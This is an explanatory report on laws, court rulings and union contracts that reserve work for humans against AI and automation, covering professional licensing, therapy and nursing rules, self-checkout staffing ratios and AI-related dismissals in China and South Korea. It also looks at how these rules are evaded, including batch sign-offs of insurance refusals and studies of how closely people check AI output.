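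According to the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, one study found that reducing licensing requirements could offset more than 90% of the harm that exposure to robots does to people's chances of moving up the income ladder. The effect is remarkably large and may not carry over to AI, since the study concerns industrial robots, but its direction is plausible. A licence that requires a longer course would also slow the retraining queue in Levy Yeyati's model. Brookings' *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses* (2025) recommends loosening requirements that have nothing to do with health or safety, for example by accepting work experience in place of a degree.

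If a state used licences to protect many occupations from AI at once, it would help the people already in them but make it harder for anyone who still lost a job to get into another.

### The drone pilot and the surveyors

Michael Jones, a photographer in Goldsboro, North Carolina, used a drone to photograph land and software to join the pictures into a single detailed map. He told customers that his maps did not mark legal boundaries. In December 2018 the state's board for engineers and surveyors wrote to him that it was investigating him for surveying without a licence. According to the Institute for Justice, whose lawyers represented him, an investigator told him that even an aerial photograph containing location data counted as surveying. The following summer the board warned him that he could face criminal charges, and he stopped making maps. The board sent similar letters to at least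 five other drone businesses.

Jones sued, arguing that a map is information and that the Constitution protects his right to share it. He lost in the trial court in March 2023 and again on appeal in *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Ritter* (2024), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit. Carolina Journal reported that all three appeal judges agreed the licensing law regulated conduct rather than speech. They saw its effect on speech as incidental, so they applied a relaxed test. Techdirt's *4th Circuit Says Using Drones To Photograph Property Isn’t Protected* criticises that test for letting the state rely on problems that might never arise. On 20 April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Law360's *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Andrew Ritter*.

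Another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, had been less deferential when Mississippi's surveying board tried to stop a company called Vizaline from selling maps to banks. It ruled that licensing rules are not wholly exempt from free-speech review, and the board then gave up. The law still differs by region, so an AI company that defended its advice as speech would have a better chance in some states than in others.

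The North Carolina ruling shows that a licensing board can stop an unlicensed operator from making maps by drone, a new and cheaper method, even when the maps do not replace a legal survey. But a licensed surveyor can fly the same drone and sell the same map. Jones said that a drone could collect in ten minutes what might take a crew several hours, and a surveyor who owns one has just as much reason to do without the crew.

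### Software that does legal work

The legal profession has had a similar dispute over software for much longer. LegalZoom, an American company, asks customers questions online and uses the answers to fill in wills, company registrations and other documents. The North Carolina State Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, told the company to stop in 2008. LegalZoom sued in 2011, and a 2015 settlement let it continue if it had a lawyer licensed in the state review its blank templates and told customers that the forms were no substitute for a lawyer's advice. In 2016 the legislature wrote similar conditions into law by changing the definition of legal practice.

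This settlement kept a lawyer involved but created almost no work for lawyers, because one lawyer can review a will template in an afternoon and thousands of people can then use it. The case also shows that a reservation covers only the work that the law defines as part of the practice, so the legislature could let software in without abolishing the lawyer's licence.

In January 2023, Joshua Browder, the founder of DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", planned to have a chatbot speak through an earpiece to tell a defendant in traffic court what to say. He said he dropped the plan after state bar officials warned him that he could go to jail. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, later accused the company of never testing whether its service was as good as a human lawyer's. An order that became final in 2025 required DoNotPay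 to pay $193,000 and barred it from claiming that its service matches a lawyer's unless it has evidence.

A company can overcome the commission's objection by testing its software and showing that it works, but no test result would have allowed the chatbot to practise law, because only a person can qualify. Yet regulators could approve legal software as they approve medical devices. They can run a program through thousands of past cases before anyone relies on it, which they cannot do with a newly qualified lawyer.

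### AI in the hands of a licence holder

A licence blocks rival providers, such as an AI company that wants to sell tax advice directly to the public, but it usually doesn't stop a licensed accountant from using the same AI. The effect on jobs depends largely on the AI tools that licence holders use.

Suppose a city has 100 licensed accountants who each prepare 300 tax returns a year, or 30,000 in all. AI then lets each of them prepare 600. If the number of returns stays the same, the city needs only 50 accountants. If lower prices attract another 9,000 returns from people who used to do their own, it needs 65. Demand would have to double to keep all 100 busy. The licence still protects some jobs, because without it customers might take their returns straight to the AI company and the city might need only a handful of accountants. But half the jobs could disappear even if everyone followed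 the licensing law.

People who work for licence holders have less protection. An accountant's bookkeepers and receptionists probably have no licence, and neither do many members of a survey crew. Their employer can replace them with AI, but licensing rules prevent them from using the same AI to start a competing business. The savings then go to the licence holder or, if enough licence holders compete, to customers.

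Doctors differ from accountants because patients already wait to see them. If AI let every American doctor see 40% more patients, the country would have the equivalent of about 3.8 doctors per 1,000 people, the present OECD average, without training or dismissing anyone. A larger increase could begin to reduce the number of doctors the country needs. Licensing would not prevent that, because it doesn't limit how many patients a doctor may treat with AI's help.

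## Laws, court rulings and contracts that keep work from AI

Legislators wrote most licensing laws to keep out unqualified people, and they exclude machines only as a side effect. Since 2023, legislators, judges and unions have also made rules aimed directly at AI and driverless vehicles. Most of these rules reserve an activity or a decision for a person without setting how many people an employer must have. They cost employers little and probably keep few people in work. Rules that would reserve whole jobs have met more resistance.

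### Therapists and nurses

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. The *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* requires a licensed professional to conduct any therapy offered to the public, including therapy offered through AI on the internet. Therapists may still use AI for billing, scheduling and session notes. AI may also draft treatment plans if the therapist reviews and approves them, but it may not talk to clients, make decisions about their treatment or detect their emotions. Clients must agree in writing before AI works from a recording or transcript of their session. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

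The act's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers. *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), from the state's licensing department, IDFPR, gives the same reason and adds that the law will protect the jobs of thousands of mental health workers. If a chatbot turned out to be as safe as a therapist, job protection would be the only reason left for the rule, and the act gives companies no procedure for proving that a product is safe.

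The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), which took full effect in July 2025, bars companies from offering an AI system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. That wording probably does not cover general-purpose chatbots, even though people confide in them. Practitioners, including psychiatrists, may use AI for office work but not to treat patients directly.

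Nevada's public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists or social workers. This protects the work more than the staff, because a school without a counsellor does not have to hire one. The state's education department must also write a policy on how school staff may use AI in counselling, including a method for checking whether the AI is accurate and effective. These checks could produce useful evidence, though good results would not lift the ban.

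The Reason Foundation argues in *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that the ban could deny people a safe and effective new treatment. This is a serious problem wherever therapists have long waiting lists, because people waiting for care lose an alternative while therapists who are already fully booked gain almost nothing. Whether those people are better off without chatbots depends on how safe the chatbots are, which is a reason to test them.

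Like accountants, therapists may need fewer colleagues if they use AI themselves. Suppose a therapist sees 25 clients a week for an hour each and spends another 12 minutes writing up each session. If software wrote the notes, she could see 30 clients in the same time, so five therapists could do the work of six. The bans help newcomers who can get a licence, but do not guarantee that anyone will hire them.

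Oregon took the narrower step of protecting nurses' job titles. Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon lawmakers seek to specify only humans can be nurses* (2025) describes the outcry among nurses after the company Hippocratic AI announced software for low-risk phone calls to patients and compared its price of $9 an hour with a nurse's $90. State representative Travis Nelson, a nurse, introduced a one-page bill in response. He wanted to let patients refuse treatment that involved AI, but did not expect a bill that broad to pass in time.

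The Oregon Legislature's *Relating to the use of nursing titles* (2025) bars AI software from using certain nursing titles and their abbreviations. The first version was broader, banning any "nonhuman entity" from using the title "nurse" or anything similar. According to BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation, the listed titles include registered nurse, nurse practitioner and certified nursing assistant, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The law does not limit what work the software can do, so a hospital can still use it to phone patients after surgery for a tenth of a nurse's wage, as long as it does not use one of the listed titles.

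HB 2748 does almost nothing to save jobs, but legislators had a different problem in mind. The *HB 2748 Staff Measure Summary* (Nieubuurt, 2025) lists the spread of AI in health care and the risk of confusing patients as the two issues the committee discussed. The law can help with that confusion, because patients who know they are talking to software can ask for a person.

### Decisions about insurance and dismissal

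Seven American states passed laws in the past year that require a human to take part in decisions about insurance coverage or payment, according to Rinehart. California had already passed its Physicians Make Decisions Act in 2024, which requires a doctor to review any AI decision to deny coverage.

The California rule helps patients more than it helps job seekers. Suppose an insurer's software handles 100,000 treatment requests a year and recommends refusing 10,000. It can approve the other 90,000 by itself. If a doctor spends ten minutes on each recommended refusal, the reviews take about 1,670 hours, or one full-time job. If the doctor spends one minute on each, the law creates a tenth of a job and protects patients less.

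California extended the same approach to employment in 2026. *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring human oversight when employers use automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, pointed to software that had led employers to fire people by mistake. The law protects every worker from unfair dismissal by machine, but an employer may still replace a worker with AI if a manager makes the decision. In the same week, Newsom signed a law that bans lawyers from handing core work entirely to AI.

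### Drivers and cashiers

Newsom has been less willing to reserve jobs for humans. He vetoed a bill to require human drivers in commercial delivery vehicles and another to discourage the automation of dock work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (2025). Colorado's governor also vetoed a human-driver bill. A driver requirement would have applied to every vehicle, so it would have helped aspiring drivers as well as current ones. It would also have removed most of the reason to buy a driverless van, because the owner would still have to pay someone to be in it.

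India's transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, has taken the opposite position from these governors. He said in December 2023 that he would never allow driverless cars into the country because they would take drivers' jobs, and he had said much the same in 2017. Few politicians have so openly cited jobs as the reason to keep out a technology that might also be safer. But a successor could drop this position without repealing a law. India also gives up little by keeping driverless cars out while drivers' wages are low and the cars are expensive. American railroads similarly gave up little in 1937 when they promised firemen a place on a few hundred diesels.

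Rhode Island has passed the clearest new staffing rule. From 1 January 2027, grocery stores there must keep one staffed checkout open for every three self-service checkouts in use. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026) exempts the hours before 8 a.m. and after 8 p.m., declared emergencies and severe weather. Employees watching the self-service machines may not do other work at the same time. The act has no end date, and stores must replace clerks who leave to keep the same number of machines running.

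The act's supporters openly wanted to save jobs. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts signed* (2026), one sponsor, Representative Megan Cotter, says "this is a jobs issue", and Governor Dan McKee says the state is protecting jobs. They also mention elderly customers who struggle with the machines. Cotter complains that stores have moved cashiers from full-time to part-time work, leaving many dependent on public benefits. But the act sets no minimum hours per employee, so a store can meet the ratio entirely with part-timers.

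The act applies to businesses that make most of their income from groceries, including some household goods such as detergent. According to Legal Newsline, this covers Walmart and Target, but Target may not qualify because it also sells a lot of clothes and furniture. The definition could also lead chains to dispute what counts as a grocery. Earlier versions of the bill would have required more staff, at first one clerk for every machine and later one for every two.

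The fines are low. A first violation brings a written warning. After that, a store pays four hours' wages for each day it breaks the rule, at the rate of its best-paid hourly clerk, up to $500 a day. A store with nine self-service checkouts and one staffed checkout would need two more clerks for the 12 hours from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., which costs $432 a day at $18 an hour. If its best-paid clerk earns $25 an hour, the fine is $100 a day. The store would save money by paying the fine, but if it has not complied within 30 days of receiving notice, it also breaks the state's law on deceptive trade practices. It could also switch off six of the nine machines and keep its one clerk, which would satisfy the ratio without creating any work and make customers wait longer.

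Three Californian cities passed similar rules before Rhode Island did. Long Beach's took effect in September 2025, followed by Costa Mesa's and Santa Ana's in 2026. *From Long Beach to Providence* (Rosenquist and Stilley, 2026) explains that these ordinances also cover drug stores and require one employee to supervise every three self-checkout machines. They limit self-service customers to 15 items, and penalties can reach $1,000 per employee per day, which gives stores much less reason to pay the fine and keep breaking the rules. Stores must also provide at least one staffed checkout, but most of the required work is supervising machines, which may last longer than ordinary cashiering as customers get used to serving themselves.

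Other places have considered similar measures without adopting them. An Oregon union federation proposed a limit of two self-service machines per store in 2019, but the measure never reached the ballot. Bills in Connecticut and Washington failed when the legislatures adjourned in 2026. Massachusetts, Ohio and New York City were still considering bills that summer.

### Dismissals in China

Chinese courts have protected individual workers by ruling that AI is not a sufficient reason to dismiss them. The best-known case involves Zhou, a quality supervisor who joined a technology company in Hangzhou in November 2022. He matched users' questions with language models and filtered out illegal or private content. When AI took over this work, the company offered him a lower position with a pay cut from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan a month. He refused, and the company dismissed him with an offer of 311,695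 yuan, about a year's pay. He then won before an arbitration panel, a district court and, in a judgment published in April 2026, the city's intermediate court, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026).

The dispute was about a phrase in China's Labor Contract Law, which lets an employer end a contract when a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes it impossible to carry out. The court ruled that the phrase refers to events such as a merger or a relocation, and that the company had not shown that the contract was impossible to carry out. It also ruled that a job with 40% less pay was not a reasonable alternative.

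A Beijing arbitration panel had used similar reasoning in a case published in December 2025. The worker, Liu, had collected map data by hand since 2009, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). His employer switched to automated collection in early 2024. The panel treated the switch as the company's own choice and held that the company could not pass the risk of new technology on to its staff. Caixin Global's *Chinese courts rule companies cannot fire workers simply to replace them* (2026) concludes that firms must retrain such workers or find them another reasonable position.

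These rulings make dismissal more expensive, but employers can still replace workers if they pay. In Guangzhou, a graphic designer named Wei received 41,000 yuan when AI took over the job he had held for more than three years. The court ordered the company to pay another 35,000 yuan ($5,200), according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026). Chinese severance pay is usually about a month's wages for each year of service, so the extra sum was worth a few months of his wages, which a company would recover quickly if AI saved it his whole salary. The payment is small for anyone who cannot find similar work. That may be difficult for the Hangzhou worker, who is 35, an age many Chinese technology companies consider too old.

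The rulings apply only to workers who bring a case. Eli Friedman, a labour researcher at Cornell University, told NPR that China's government has neither the capacity nor the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. The courts publish these judgments as examples for others to follow, so they may influence employers who would rather avoid a dispute. But they do not help people who have never had a contract. Nearly one in six Chinese people aged 16 to 24 could not find work in June 2026, and a firm that expects trouble dismissing staff has another reason not to hire young people.

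### South Korea's proposed levy

In South Korea, two members of parliament introduced three bills on 14 August 2026 that would charge companies for replacing workers. According to the Korean-language article *AI 전환 충격 선제 대응한다…이해민, 'AI 기본사회법' 발의* (이, 2026), a company whose use of AI or automation significantly affects jobs would pay a levy into a fund to support people through the change. The government could reduce or cancel the levy for companies that keep their workforce or create new jobs, and for those that can show they are unable to pay much.

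The bills would require employers planning a large change in their workforce to give notice and consult first. The government would decide by decree what counts as large. Companies would also have to plan retraining, and those that met their duties could get tax relief. Everyone would have a right to retraining, help with finding new work and a minimum standard of living.

The levy is closer to the automation taxes that economists have studied than to a job reservation, because an employer could pay it and use AI anyway. The exemption could help newcomers, depending on how the government defines keeping a workforce. If a company that shrinks through retirements has to pay the levy, it has a reason to replace people who leave, but if only dismissals count, it can stop hiring without paying.

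Xinhua's *AI proliferation threatens S. Korean youth jobs, central bank report warns* (2026) describes a Bank of Korea study that found 285,000 fewer young people in work than four years earlier. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of the lost jobs, though their employment of people in their fifties grew over the same period. In information services, youth employment fell by 31.4%. South Korea's shrinking youth population explains part of the fall, but not why it was so concentrated in exposed industries. The bank found less harm where firms used AI to help workers rather than to replace them.

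To apply the levy, officials would also have to decide which job losses AI had caused. In 2025 New York added a question about AI and automation to the notices that companies file before mass layoffs, and by October no employer had given either as a reason. Yet a recruitment firm, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, had counted about 17,000 job losses across the United States that year for which companies cited AI or automation. Some of the difference arises because the firm's count covers the whole country, but companies also have little reason to report this on an official form, and they would have even less if they had to pay a levy as a result.

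The bills were still proposals at the end of August, when the president's office chose one of their two sponsors, Lee Hae-min, as its senior secretary for AI. Edaily's *이해민 AI수석 “AI 전환서 사람이 탈락하면 안돼”…‘AI 기본사회법’ 탄력* (2026) suggests that the choice has given the bills momentum.

The rules differ most in who gains and in what it costs to break them:

| Rule | Who gains most | Does it help entrants? | Penalty |
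|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy act | Licensed therapists | Yes, if they get a licence | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada therapy law | Licensed mental health workers | Yes, if they get a licence | Up to $15,000 per violation for companies; professional discipline for practitioners |
| Rhode Island checkout act | Grocery clerks | Yes, because stores must refill posts | A warning, then up to $500 a day |
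| Chinese rulings | The worker who sues | No | Extra compensation |
| South Korean bills | Current workers | Possibly, through the exemption | A levy |

The three American statutes in the table have no end date, so they reserve the work permanently, even though no legislature has argued that shoppers will always need a human cashier. The Chinese rulings protect a worker only until that worker leaves the job.

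### Writers, actors and car workers

Unions have sometimes negotiated more specific limits on AI than legislators have enacted. The 2023 strikes by Hollywood's writers and actors ended in contracts with detailed terms on AI. Under the writers' contract, AI could not count as a writer, and nothing it produced could count as a script for credit and pay. Studios had to tell writers if any material they gave them came from AI. Writers could use AI if the studio agreed, but studios could not require them to.

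Those terms mainly stopped studios from cutting a writer's fee by calling her work a revision of a machine's draft. A part of the contract that did not mention AI did more to keep people employed. It required most television series to hire a minimum of three to six writers, depending on the number of episodes, unless one person wrote every script. This rule is much like the minimum gang on the docks, and it can help new writers because it applies to posts rather than to named people. But it applies only when a studio makes a series, so it cannot stop studios from making fewer series.

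The actors' contract relied mostly on consent. A studio needed an actor's permission to make a digital copy of them and had to pay to use the copy. Before using an entirely artificial performer, it had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. Consent gives a well-known actor something valuable to sell, but it is worth much less to a beginner, who may lose the part if she refuses. Background actors had firmer protection because studios could not count digital copies towards the number of extras the contract required them to hire.

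The unions could take breaches to arbitration, but the protections were temporary. The writers' contract ran to 1 May 2026 and the actors' to 30 June 2026, so each union had to bargain over AI again within three years. Short contracts let both sides adjust as the technology changes, but if studios need a union's members less each year, the union will negotiate from a weaker position each time.

After Hyundai showed its plans for humanoid robots in January 2026, its union in South Korea asked for a veto, saying that no robots could enter the company's factories without an agreement. American dockworkers have a weaker protection, because their 2025 contract sends unresolved disputes over new technology to an arbitrator.

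People Matters' *South Korea pushes AI job protection bill following Hyundai's humanoid robot plans* cites analysts who expect each robot to cost about 14 million won ($9,700) a year to maintain, compared with about 130 million won for a worker. If a robot did one person's work, Hyundai would save 116 million won a year, before the cost of buying the robot. If the displaced worker's next job paid 60 million won less, Hyundai could make up the difference and still keep 56 million. A robot that ran day and night might replace more than one worker and save much more. With savings this large, the veto is probably most valuable to current workers as a way to negotiate good compensation for accepting the robots. People who hoped to work at Hyundai later would need the union to bargain for new jobs as well.

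The dispute has already prompted a bill in parliament. Asia Business Daily's *Choi Eunseok* reports that Choi, an opposition member, cited the union when he introduced it in February. According to HRD's *South Korea pushes AI job protection bill*, it would require the national AI strategy to cover job security and help for workers moving into new roles. This would oblige the government to plan, but it would not stop Hyundai from installing robots.

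### How to measure the effects

Rhode Island's law cannot have had its full effect yet because stores do not have to comply until January 2027, so researchers still have time to collect figures from before the change. The best comparison would be with stores of the same chains just across the border in Connecticut. Massachusetts is a riskier choice because it may pass its own law. Researchers would need the hours that clerks work, not only the number of clerks, because a store can meet the ratio by splitting one full-time job into two part-time ones. Grocery prices and queue lengths would show how any extra work affected customers. Long Beach allows a similar comparison with nearby cities from September 2025.

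For therapy, the useful figures are the number of working therapists, their fees and patients' waiting times in Illinois and Nevada, which have bans, and in similar states without one. Waiting times matter most. If they grow faster in Illinois and Nevada while the number of therapists and their fees do not change, the bans are reducing patients' access to care without creating jobs.

The Chinese rulings are harder to assess, because a rise in compensation would show only that some workers won. The rulings' effect on employment also depends on how many people companies decide not to hire because of them. To measure this, researchers would need to compare hiring records by age from firms in cities where courts have publicised such cases with records from firms elsewhere.

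## How reservation rules are evaded

An occupation can stay legally reserved for humans and still lose most of its work. An employer can have one person approve large volumes of machine output, give the tasks to staff or software outside the protected occupation, or move them to a place where the rule does not apply. Customers can also use AI themselves, in which case no provider breaks the rule. Much of this is lawful, so heavier fines would not stop it.

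### One signature for thousands of decisions

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, uses a system called PxDx, which compares each test or treatment with a list of the conditions for which Cigna accepts it and sends mismatches to a company doctor. In 2023 the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that these doctors signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

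According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One doctor refused 121,000 in two months. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, or about a third of one full-time doctor's hours over the period. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 150 doctors. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

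But a stricter rule would probably not have created 150 jobs. Before PxDx, Cigna often paid small claims without question because a review cost more than the claim. In 2014 it estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would let it refuse 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. Former executives said an ordinary refusal can cost a few hundred dollars to process. An insurer that had to review such claims properly would lose money on each refusal, so it would probably go back to paying them, which would help patients more than it would help doctors looking for work.

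Cigna disputes much of this. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit by patients, it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors check the procedure, diagnosis code and coverage policy before approving a refusal. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The judge dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits but let some patients continue arguing that Cigna had breached its duties to them. Their health plans left decisions about medical necessity to a "medical director". According to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*, the court thought Cigna had abused its discretion by interpreting that phrase to allow an automated decision. The ruling was preliminary, and trial is scheduled for 30 November 2027, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

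Lawyers have also signed machine output without checking it. In 2023 a New York court imposed a $5,000 fine in Mata v. Avianca after lawyers filed a document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The case is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, the legal scholar Charlotin's database of such filings. Vaquill AI, a legal-software vendor, counted 587 American entries involving a lawyer by October 2026. The count includes only lawyers who were caught, so it can't be used to estimate how many check their filings properly.

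Review can also become thin without anyone trying to evade a rule. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. No law reserved code review for people. By April 2026 engineers were submitting 3.1 times as many code changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by software rose from 19% to 84%.

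Reviewers still commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, because the total number of changes had grown so much. The company therefore needed more human review, though far less than the same output would once have required. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that engineers later reversed. This suggests that the lighter review did no obvious harm, although the measure would miss faults that take months to appear.

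### How closely people check AI

When reviewers do read what they sign, they still miss many errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the accounting rules. They rejected fewer figures when they had to correct the ones they rejected, and a bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference.

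Even professionals can fail to correct AI's mistakes. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of schoolwork marked 5 out of 10. The sheet said which of the five answers were right, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark. When the work deserved 8, the teachers' own marks were about 0.3 points (22%) further from the fair mark if the label said that AI, rather than a colleague, had given the 5. When the work deserved 2, the label made no difference.

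In a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in AI, those given sound advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. Those given advice with errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

But people do not always defer to machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. A reviewer who overrules correct advice is doing real work but making the decisions worse.

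*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found both problems in a fact-checking experiment. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, and they also gave too much weight to their own judgment. With GPT-4o, a leading model of mid-2024, accuracy was highest when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. The paper estimates that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best mix of people and AI would be barely more accurate than AI alone. If that holds for other work, an employer gains almost nothing from careful human review and has good reason to make it as brief as the law permits.

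Even careful human review may need fewer people with AI assistance. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI tool helped people check the paperwork in lawsuits where the defendant had not responded. Their accuracy rose by 6% and their time per item fell by over 25%. A court that adopted the tool could do the same work with three reviewers instead of four while keeping a person in every decision.

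### Work that moves outside the protected title

English law reserves the conduct of litigation for authorised people, mainly solicitors. Law firms had long given much of the work to trainees and other staff without that status. In September 2025 the High Court ruled that such staff could not conduct litigation even under supervision, as the law firm Clyde & Co recounts. The case arose from a dispute over legal fees in which a firm's head of commercial litigation had started the proceedings.

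The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on 31 March 2026. Solicitors Journal's *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* reports that unauthorised staff may do the work if an authorised person keeps responsibility for it and arranges proper supervision. The authorised person is then legally conducting the litigation, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The judges left the details of supervision to the profession's regulators (LexisNexis' *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* (2026)).

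The reserved work can therefore continue with far fewer title-holders. If each solicitor can properly supervise five other people, a department of 60 needs only ten solicitors. This is bad for solicitors but good for the other 50, who include trainees and people who can't afford to qualify fully. The High Court's stricter reading would have protected the title but harmed them.

The judgment was about people, but an employer can also hand tasks to software and keep one professional responsible for the result. Nobody then gets the 50 junior jobs. Rules that restrict only job titles, such as Oregon's for nurses, are especially easy to satisfy this way.

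### Customers who do the work themselves

Licensing rules for lawyers do not stop customers from replacing a lawyer with AI. Courts generally let people represent themselves, and a person who asks a chatbot to draft their own legal claim is not practising law on anyone else's behalf.

Charlotin's database gives some evidence of this. Of the 1,492 American entries Vaquill AI counted, about 900, or 61%, did not involve a lawyer. thenote.app's *AI Hallucinations Are Exploding In U.S. Courts, New Study Finds* likewise attributes over 60% of recorded errors to people representing themselves, and reports that incidents grew from 25 in early 2025 to 249 in the last quarter of that year.

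These figures count mistakes made with AI, not how often people use it. People without legal training are probably worse at spotting an invented case, which would exaggerate their share of AI use. Many of them could not have afforded a lawyer anyway, so their use of AI took no work from lawyers. To measure the work lost, researchers would need to know how many people stopped hiring lawyers, which the database doesn't record.

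States can enforce a ban on self-service in some trades, as New Jersey does with petrol, because an inspector can see a driver using a pump and the station owner has a business to lose. To stop people from asking a chatbot about their taxes or marriage, a government would have to watch what they type at home or make AI companies refuse to answer. If the companies complied, customers would lose free advice, and many could switch to a model that runs on their own computer.

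### Work that leaves the jurisdiction

There seems to be no documented case yet of a company moving work abroad to escape a rule that reserves the work for humans rather than AI. These rules are new, and most cover work that has to happen near the customer. The closest precedent is from the docks, where companies could avoid the longshoremen's packing rules by repacking containers more than 50 miles inland.

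Etzioni's argument in GeekWire against taxing AI use also applies to reserving occupations. He points out that AI now runs on laptops and phones, and on servers in any country that declines to join an agreement. Reservation rules are therefore easier to evade for accounting or translation, which can be done anywhere, than for childminding, which must be done in person.

Manufactured goods raise a similar problem. Suppose a local factory that must employ people makes a chair for $120, while an automated foreign factory can deliver one for $80. The local factory can close even if it follows the rule.

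### A hundred professionals with AI

A simple calculation shows how much work can disappear even when everybody follows the rule. Suppose a law reserves an occupation for 100 licensed professionals, and AI triples what each can do. The number needed afterwards is

$$N = 100 \times \frac{d\,(1-s)}{p}$$

where *d* is demand compared with its old level, *p* is output per person compared with its old level, and *s* is the share of the work that moves to other job titles, to customers or abroad.

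| Demand | Output triples, no work leaves | Output triples, a quarter of the work leaves | Output rises sixfold, no work leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 33 | 25 | 17 |
| Doubles | 67 | 50 | 33 |
| Triples | 100 | 75 | 50 |

If AI lets each professional do three times as much work, demand has to triple to keep everyone employed. Suppose labour is the only cost. If customers get the whole saving, the price falls by two-thirds, and demand triples if they keep spending the same total amount. If the professionals pass on only half the saving, the price falls by a third, and customers would have to spend twice as much as before for demand to triple. A licence makes it more likely that professionals keep part of the saving, because it keeps out AI companies that would undercut them. It can raise the incomes of the professionals who remain while reducing their number.

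A rule that protects only the title does not control any of the three quantities in the formula, so the number of jobs it saves can vary. Suppose ten professionals would have kept their work without the rule, regardless of demand. The rule saves 23 jobs if demand stays fixed and 90 if it triples. If demand stays fixed and a later model raises each professional's output to six times the old level, the rule saves seven.

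### Ways to enforce the rule

A government could instead regulate how much work each person does. To compare the costs, suppose that before AI each of the 100 professionals handled 500 cases a year, spent three hours on each and earned $100,000. Each case then cost $200 in labour. With AI, a case takes one hour and costs $67. In the table, demand stays at 50,000 cases and no work moves elsewhere.

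| Measure | Posts kept | Extra cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 500 cases a year per person | 100 | $133 a case | Firms redefine or combine cases |
| Minimum of two hours per case | 67 | $67 a case | The clock runs while nobody reads |
| Staffing ratio | Depends on the unit | Pay of the extra staff | Software has no natural unit to count |
| Audit of decisions | 33, if the work passes | Under one inspector's time for 400 cases | Good AI can pass with little human work |
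| Rules on imported services | Depends on how much work would leave | Higher prices for customers | Hard to apply to private use |

A caseload cap is the most direct protection for jobs and the most expensive. In the example, customers or employers give up the whole saving from AI, about $6.7 million a year. If demand rises and too few people hold the licence, the cap also creates a queue. A generous cap of 1,000 refusals a month would have prevented the worst of the Cigna case, because the doctor who signed 121,000 refusals in two months would have had to stop at 2,000.

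A minimum time per case is easy to record but does not guarantee attention. Beck and colleagues found no simple correlation between the time participants spent and their accuracy. Slower participants were somewhat more accurate once the researchers adjusted for other differences between people, so a minimum might help a little. But participants spent just as long on wrong figures as on right ones, which suggests a time log would not show whether a reviewer had noticed a problem.

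Staffing ratios work best where inspectors can count the things being staffed, such as checkouts or trains. One AI program can serve ten customers or ten thousand, so requiring one person per program would do little to preserve jobs. A regulator could instead require one professional for every 500 clients, which is effectively a caseload cap.

Audits test whether reviewers are really checking the machine's decisions. According to *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater* (2026), Britain's data protection regulator advises organisations to give reviewers manageable caseloads, the authority to overrule the machine, and a log for recording their reasons. A log alone can mislead, because a reviewer who never overrules the machine may be careless or may have a very accurate machine. An inspector could tell the difference by planting errors to see whether the reviewer catches them, as the researchers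 did in their experiments.

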